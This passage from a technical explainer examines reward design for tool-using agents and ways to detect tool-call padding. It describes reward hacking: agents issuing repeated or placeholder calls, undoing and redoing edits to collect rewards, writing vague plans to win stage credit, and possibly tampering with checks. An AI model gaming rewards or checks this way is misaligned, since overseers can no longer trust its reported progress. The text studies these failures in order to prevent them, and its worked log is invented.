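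The stage judge therefore has as much influence in this group as the task's real tests do in a group where half the attempts succeed. Wang and colleagues use stage scores in failed groups because the outcome gives no signal there, which also means that nothing else can correct the judge's mistakes.

Scoring each stage is less dangerous than giving a bonus for each call. The stage score depends on what the agent achieved, and the training objective averages over the steps in a stage, so ten steps in a completed stage carry no more total weight than two. An agent gains from adding unnecessary steps only if they lead the judge to conclude that it completed the stage.

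Wang and colleagues removed the tool-call score and repeated a 30-step training run. The agent learned to print fixed text, reread the same files and run placeholder commands. It issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than an agent trained with the full reward, but solved 49.4% of software tasks compared with that agent's 56.0%. With the full reward, the flagged behaviour almost disappeared, so the gaps in the rules don't seem to have mattered much in practice.

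This is one of the clearer examples of tool-call inflation, even though the reward gave no direct credit for calls. The evidence comes from a single run of each version, but the changes in accuracy and behaviour both support this interpretation.

The comparison with outcome-only training is harder to interpret. On software tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO improved for 15 steps, then fell back to roughly where it started by step 20. With the full method, the model improved throughout the 30-step run and passed GRPO's best result within 10 steps. On command-line tasks, the full method was ahead of GRPO throughout an 80-step run.

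But the full method also changes how training compares steps, and it uses strong models such as Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help produce its stage scores. Some of the benefit may come from those models' knowledge. Counting training steps also leaves out the resources needed to judge every attempt.

A chess task shows what stage scores can add and where they go wrong. The agent had to write a list of text substitutions that produces every legal move from a given position. Wang and colleagues tested it at four points in the training of a larger model:

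| Training step | Final tests passed | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| 40 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| 80 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 120 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

The outcome score is −1 in each of the first three rows, while the share of completed stages rises. At step 80, the judge approved the final testing stage even though the agent's solution failed two of the real tests. The agent's castling rule allowed the king to castle out of check. Its plan required only a clear path and the right to castle, so the stage containing the rule also counted as complete.

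Because the agent wrote that plan itself, it could make stages easier to complete by writing vaguer plans. Wang and colleagues reduce this incentive by training the planning part on the outcome alone, so an easily satisfied plan gets no reward in the planning phase unless it helps solve the task.

### Counting the checks that pass

Developers can avoid judging the agent's steps by measuring how much of the task it has completed. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, did this for a command-line agent with 122 billion parameters. Each training task comes with a set of checks, and the agent's reward is

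$$R = \frac{P}{20}$$

where $P$ is the number of checks that pass at the end. They call this a dense process reward, but it arrives only once, after the attempt. It is really an outcome reward with partial credit. A second network, called a critic, learns to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt, and training uses its predictions to assign credit to earlier steps.

Yang and colleagues reward the number of checks passed rather than the share because their harder tasks have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks gives 0.5 points, while passing 2 of 4 gives 0.1. The drawback is that the last check adds no more reward than any other, so an agent that passes 19 of 20 gets 95% of the available reward for a task it has failed. Under ThinkingBox's all-or-nothing scoring, it would get nothing.

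The agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The test gives no partial credit, so the agent was completing more tasks, not just passing more checks. The 64.0% comes from the best of the checkpoints evaluated during training, so it may slightly overstate the gain.

The reward's share of the gain is unclear. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 47.2%, but it started from a weaker model and used different tasks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't run a matched comparison.

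The agent also takes many more turns. During training, the average doubled from about 10 to 21, then levelled off while success kept improving. On the benchmark, the average rose from 31.5 turns before reinforcement learning to 94.4 after it. On the hardest tasks, success rose only from about 30% to 33%. In six representative failures, the agent used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40 on the same tasks.

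Partial credit gives an agent a reason to keep trying after it has little chance of finishing, since one more check always earns another 0.05 points. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow out of control and suspected that this incentive was the cause. The larger model didn't show the same growth during training.

Agents can also take extra turns because they forget what they have done. In one run, a configuration error caused 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarize its own history to fail. The agent repeated work it had already done, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A length penalty would not have fixed the configuration error.

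### Paying for progress as it happens

A developer could run the checks after every call and reward progress immediately. The safe way to do this is to pay for the net change. If $P_t$ is the number of checks that pass after call $t$, the reward for that call is

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

Over $N$ calls, the intermediate counts cancel, so the total reward is $P_N - P_0$, the final count minus the starting count. The agent can't increase it by undoing and redoing work, just as potential-based shaping gives no net reward for returning to the same state.

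A reward given each time a check turns from false to true looks similar but is easy to exploit. Suppose the customer wants a refund and a corrected address, with one check for each. The agent can earn the reward three times by correcting the address, restoring the old one, and repeating this twice more, without creating the refund.

| Action | Net change | Pay each time a check turns true | Pay only the first time |
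|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the address | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Restores the old address | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects the address | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Restores the old address | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects the address | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Restores the old address | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Completing both parts of the request would earn 2 points under any of these rules. If the developer gives a point each time a check turns true, the agent earns 3 points for leaving the records exactly as it found them. Giving a point only the first time each check turns true limits this inflation, but the agent still keeps a point for an address that is wrong again at the end.

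Rewarding the net change also avoids giving credit for checks that pass before the agent starts. In the refund task, the check that nothing else has changed already passes at the start. An agent that does nothing would earn 0.05 points under the formula in *T1*, but nothing for net progress. If an agent overwrites the address by mistake, it loses a point immediately, so the penalty falls on the exact call that did the damage.

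Rewards for progress and penalties for undoing it cancel exactly only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount of 1% per call, an agent that earns one point for progress on its first call and loses it by undoing that progress 100 calls later still keeps about 0.63 of a point. Yang and colleagues don't discount rewards, so the problem wouldn't arise in their setup.

The time needed to run the checks is a bigger obstacle. Yang and colleagues allow up to 15 minutes to run a task's checks, so repeating them after each of 20 turns could take hours. Even a perfect measure of progress would not reward finding the order or reading the policy, because neither call changes the records. Credit for those calls still has to come from a critic, a judge or the final result.

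### Final-state and process rewards compared

The two kinds of reward need different things to be right, and they tend to fail in different ways.

| | Final-state verifier | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it must get right | Every condition the finished task has to meet | The value of each step, including steps in unfamiliar solutions |
| When every attempt fails | Gives no signal if it only passes or fails attempts | Can still reinforce useful steps, but may also reinforce the scorer's mistakes |
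| Padding in a successful attempt | Gives full marks | Can lower the score if the scorer recognizes the padding |
| Typical exploit | Satisfy the checks without doing the task properly | Produce steps that look useful, or stop before a risky one |

A process reward depends on many more judgments than an outcome reward. Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review the stage scores for 1,200 attempts, and it found 4.84% of the scores wrong. With about five stages per attempt, roughly one attempt in five would contain at least one wrong score if the errors were independent. The error rate could also rise during training, because training reinforces behaviour that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

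A verifier makes fewer judgments, but a single gap in it can make all of them unreliable. The checks in *T1* run inside the environment that the agent controls, and nothing detects whether the agent has tampered with them. Yang and colleagues rely mainly on removing tasks with obvious shortcuts before training. A process reward based on those checks would have the same weakness.

When a task has a reliable final check, it usually makes sense to keep that check as the main reward and supplement it with step scores. Ma and colleagues got their improvements this way, as did Wang and colleagues. When Cheng and colleagues relied on step scores alone, every run ended in reward hacking.

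The final check is useful even when it isn't part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues kept recording whether answers were correct while training on step scores alone. At training step 270 the step scores rose, which on its own would have looked like an improvement, but correct answers fell sharply, so the hack was obvious as soon as it began.

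## How to tell useful calls from padding

An agent may make more tool calls because its training tasks have become harder or because it has learned to check its work, so a rising number of calls doesn't by itself show padding. The agent in *T1*, for example, doubled its turns during training while completing more tasks.

### When more calls help

*MiroThinker* (2025) describes a web research agent that can make up to 600 tool calls on one question. Its developer, MiroMind, rewarded correct answers, penalized bad formatting and gave no reward for making calls. Reinforcement learning made the agent's attempts much longer, and accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on average. MiroMind reports that some of the extra calls were redundant or added little, so training can improve accuracy and still leave padding in the agent's attempts.

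Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) offer a clearer comparison in *Thinking vs. Doing* because they trained the same model under different step limits. Their agent operates websites, and a step is an action such as a click or a search. The agent learned only from its successful attempts and got no reward for taking steps. The table shows its success on WebVoyager, a set of 427 web tasks, and how the length of its attempts changed on a smaller held-out set.

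| Step limit in training | Success | Steps per attempt during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | |
| 10 | 59.1% | Fell |
| 30 | 45.2% | Rose sharply early on |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | Fell, then rose |

Steps rose in both the best run and the worst. In a related experiment with a fixed limit of 20 steps, the agent at first learned to go back or try random links, apparently because those actions had occurred in successful attempts. Starting with a low limit seems to have taught the agent direct routes first. It later used the extra steps to recover from dead ends. For instance, when looking for the baking temperature in a well-reviewed apple pie recipe, it gave up on two recipes before finding one that worked.

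*AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that every model tested did better with a higher turn limit. This shows that agents can use extra turns well, but not that they needed all of them. *EdgeBench* (2026) instead tracks an agent's best result so far over time, across 134 task environments. This curve can never fall, so padding would show up only as a flat stretch.

### When fewer calls help

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* found that, among models trained to reason with tools, the strongest ones thought for longer before each call and made fewer calls, over 70% of which ran successfully. Weaker models made frequent calls after little thought, and more of their calls failed.

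A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the best recipe scored 70.9% on AIME 2024 and 68.1% on AIME 2025, two sets of competition maths problems. With the basic recipe, it scored 54.7% and 40.9%. But the recipes also differed in how far each update could change the model and in how they treated overlong responses, so the lower call count may have resulted from better training rather than caused the higher accuracy.

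Whether a call is useful probably also depends on the type of task. A maths problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model can often replace a call with more thought, but a web agent can't work out a price from a page it hasn't opened. Shen and colleagues found that asking an untrained web agent to check again before finishing raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Using a similar amount of computation for longer thinking, or for choosing among several proposed actions, raised it by less than three points.

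Even in web research, better agents can need fewer calls. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) compares two 30-billion-parameter models from MiroMind. The newer model, which had extra training in planning and reasoning at individual steps, performed 16.7% better across five tests and used about 43% fewer rounds of interaction.

### Plotting calls and success together

The simplest check is to plot calls per attempt and verified success for each saved version of the agent, using the same held-out tasks each time so that harder training tasks can't explain a rise in calls. The developer should measure success with a final-state verifier or a reference answer, because the training reward may include credit for the calls themselves. In Shen and colleagues' run with a fixed limit of 30, such a chart showed steps rising as performance got worse.

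The chart can't show whether the calls caused an improvement. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, accuracy rose along with tool use, but it rose almost as much in a run where the model nearly stopped using its tool. The chart can also be slow to reveal a problem, because success rates are noisy. With 100 tasks and a 40% success rate, the standard error is about five percentage points.

### Calls per completed task

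A developer can also divide all the calls, including those in failed attempts, by the number of completed tasks. MiroMind's test of a "local verifier" shows how much this ratio can change. The verifier prompts the agent to explore alternatives and gather feedback instead of repeatedly confirming its first idea. The test used 295 hard questions, and the table's last column is the step count divided by the accuracy.

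| Agent | Accuracy | Steps per question | Steps per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the verifier | 32.1% | 1,185 | about 3,690 |
| With the verifier | 58.5% | 211 | about 360 |

The step counts include restarts. An agent that runs out of turns without an answer discards its work and starts again, up to five times, so long failures add many steps to the count. The comparison may exaggerate the verifier's benefit, because MiroMind chose questions that the agent often failed without it.

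Calls per completed task is the inverse of OTC-PO's "tool productivity", so it too is useful only alongside the success rate.

### Repeated calls and calls with no effect

A program can flag exact repeats and calls that do nothing, as the fixed rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* do. Lookups never change the records, so they need a different rule. A lookup has no effect if it gives the agent no new information.

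MiroMind used similar rules to filter its training attempts. It removed successful attempts that pointlessly retried the same action, so training would not reinforce the retries. It also removed failed attempts that got stuck in loops, but this means the agent never receives a low score for looping.

These flags take little compute and can reveal a change early, but they miss repeats that vary slightly. They also catch some useful repeats, such as a retry after a timeout. MiroThinker keeps only its five most recent tool results in view, so it may have to reopen a page that it read ten calls ago. Giving the model more memory would address the cause of that repeat better than a penalty would.

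### Calls in failed and successful attempts

Even without padding, hard tasks can make failed attempts average more calls than successful ones, which is the same pattern expected if padding kept an agent from finishing. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at an easy task, using three calls each time, and succeeds 90 times. It also makes 100 attempts at a hard task, using 12 calls each time, and succeeds 20 times. Over both tasks, successes average 4.6 calls and failures average 11.0, even though successes and failures on each task used the same number of calls.

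Comparing the number of tool calls in successful and failed attempts at the same task works better, and GRPO already produces several attempts at each task. Some difference is still normal, because an agent that hasn't found what it needs will keep looking. A gap that widens during training is more suspicious. The comparison misses padding that is equally common in successes and failures.

### Altering what a tool returns

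These counts don't show whether the agent uses the results of its calls. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma and colleagues describe two signs of tool-call hacking, their term for earning reward while ignoring those results. The agent's calls may become narrow or repetitive, and its reasoning may stay the same even when someone changes the meaning of the results.

They found the first sign when they retrained DeepResearcher, an existing research agent, with more tools and rewards only for format and correct answers. Web searches came to make up 94.6% of its calls. Only 3.2% went to the tool that opens pages and extracts relevant content. Ma and colleagues measure this kind of narrowing with

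$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ and $K$ is the number of tools. The value is 1 if the agent uses every tool equally and 0 if it uses only one. A low value isn't always a fault, since some tasks need only one tool. It also gives no information about the total number of calls, so the collapse doesn't by itself show tool-call inflation.

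Ma and colleagues tested for the second sign by replacing the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information, while their own agent marked the response as unhelpful and tried another tool. They show one example from each agent and report that the contrast was consistent, but don't give a rate.

Their agent had learned to do this through two rewards for individual steps. After each tool result, the agent must say whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the evidence by its identifier. The citation reward is +1 if the statement has the right format, agrees with the citations and cites only real evidence, and −1 otherwise. Averaging the score over the steps keeps extra searches from increasing it.

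The perturbation reward tests whether the "helpful" verdict depends on the evidence:

$$R_{\text{pt}} = s\,(q' - q)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the agent calls the real result helpful, and $q'$ is the probability after the evidence changes. If the agent originally said yes, the program replaces the cited evidence with unrelated text and sets $s$ to −1, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.7. If the agent said no, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and sets $s$ to +1, so the agent earns a reward when the probability rises. An agent that ignores the evidence earns about zero because its probability barely changes.

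A third reward scores the final answer. Early in training, it mainly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, it shifts towards measuring whether the answer is correct. The total reward is the average of the three.

The citation reward lets an agent make one pointless search, correctly label it unhelpful, and receive a third of a point that it wouldn't get for answering directly. This works like a one-time tool-use bonus, although the other two rewards discourage the agent from ignoring useful evidence.

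The full method beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven sets of general questions, by 4.2 to 10.6 points according to a model judge. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the new agent's score on a set of biomedical questions by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the original DeepResearcher. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone gave much lower scores, so the demonstrations can't explain the whole gain. But the results don't show whether the method reduces padding, because they cover accuracy and the mix of tools, not the number of calls per question.

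Altering a tool's result to test whether a call was useful can also mislead. A refund agent that has memorized the shop's policy may act correctly even if the policy page is blank. A better test is to replace the policy with one that forbids the refund and check whether the agent still grants it. If the agent refuses, that shows it reads the policy, but it may still have looked up the order far more often than necessary.

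### Switching the tool off

A more direct way to measure a tool's value is to give the agent the same questions with and without it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, did this throughout training for two image models with a crop-and-zoom tool. (They are a different team from the one behind *Proof-of-Use*.)

They define call gain as the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it. Call harm is the share that it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it. Each is the product of three rates. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong without the tool, calls the tool on half of those, and then answers 30% of that half correctly. The call gain is

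$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

or 6 points. If the model also calls the tool on half of the other 60% and spoils 10% of those answers, the call harm is 3 points. Two further terms count answers that change when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it, perhaps because the tool's description is in the prompt.

The main training runs rewarded only correct answers. The table shows averages over six tests, before and after training.

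| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
| Calls that fix an answer the model would get wrong | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Calls that spoil an answer the model would get right | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

The rates in the last two rows cover only questions of that kind on which the model called the tool. Most of the improvement also appears with the tool switched off, so better tool use does not explain all of it. Training mainly made calls less harmful. The third row somewhat understates what the models learned, because the questions they still get wrong without the tool become harder as the models improve.

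The researchers also tried a gated bonus, which added 0.1 to the reward only when the model called the tool and answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, the bonus raised both call gain and call harm. The model called the tool more often, both on questions it would have missed without it and on questions it would have answered correctly anyway. Its ability to fix wrong answers improved only modestly. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool.

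Call gain and call harm don't count padding that leaves the answer unchanged. If a model can answer a question correctly without the tool and also answers correctly after a pointless crop, neither measure includes that crop. To find such calls, a developer has to check how often the model calls the tool on questions it can answer without it.

Some of the apparent gains may also be luck. Human reviewers and a Gemini model agreed that the crop had helped in 93% of Qwen3-VL's call gains but only 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

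The method works best when the tool is optional. A refund agent can't complete any refunds without its tools, so every success would count as a call gain. Its developer would have to block one kind of call at a time, such as repeated lookups.

### A worked training log

The log below is invented. It follows a refund agent that earns 1 point for a completed task and 0.05 points per call, with a limit of 20 calls. At each training checkpoint, the developer tests it once on each of the same 100 held-out tasks.

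| Training step | Average reward | Calls per attempt | Verified success | Calls per completed task | Share of calls that are repeats | Calls per success | Calls per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 40% | 10.0 | 10% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 4.4 | 41% | 10.7 | 20% | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 5.6 | 39% | 14.4 | 38% | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 40% | 20.0 | 56% | 4.4 | 10.4 |
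| 200 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 40% | 30.0 | 71% | 4.8 | 16.8 |

The reward rises by two thirds, but the agent completes no more refunds at the end than at the start. The whole increase comes from eight extra calls per attempt, each worth 0.05 points.

The share of repeated calls is the first measure to show the problem. By step 50, it has risen from 10% (40 of 400 calls) to 20% (88 of 440), while success is up by one task and the other measures have barely moved. By step 100, calls per completed task have risen by 44%, and failed attempts contain about 50% more calls than successful ones. By step 150, calls have doubled and success hasn't changed, which makes the problem hard to dismiss on a chart of the two.

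Repeats give the earliest warning here partly because the developer has hundreds of calls to count but only 100 successes or failures, and partly because this agent repeats its lookups exactly. If the agent changed the wording each time, the program would miss the repeats, and the first clear signs would be the rise in calls per completed task and the gap between failures and successes at step 100.

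The developer still needs to check whether the repeated lookups are padding. At step 50, they could use Cui and colleagues' test by having the agent finish some attempts with and without a repeated lookup. If the agent completes just as many refunds without the lookup, the lookup is padding, and the developer can fix the reward before the number of calls triples.
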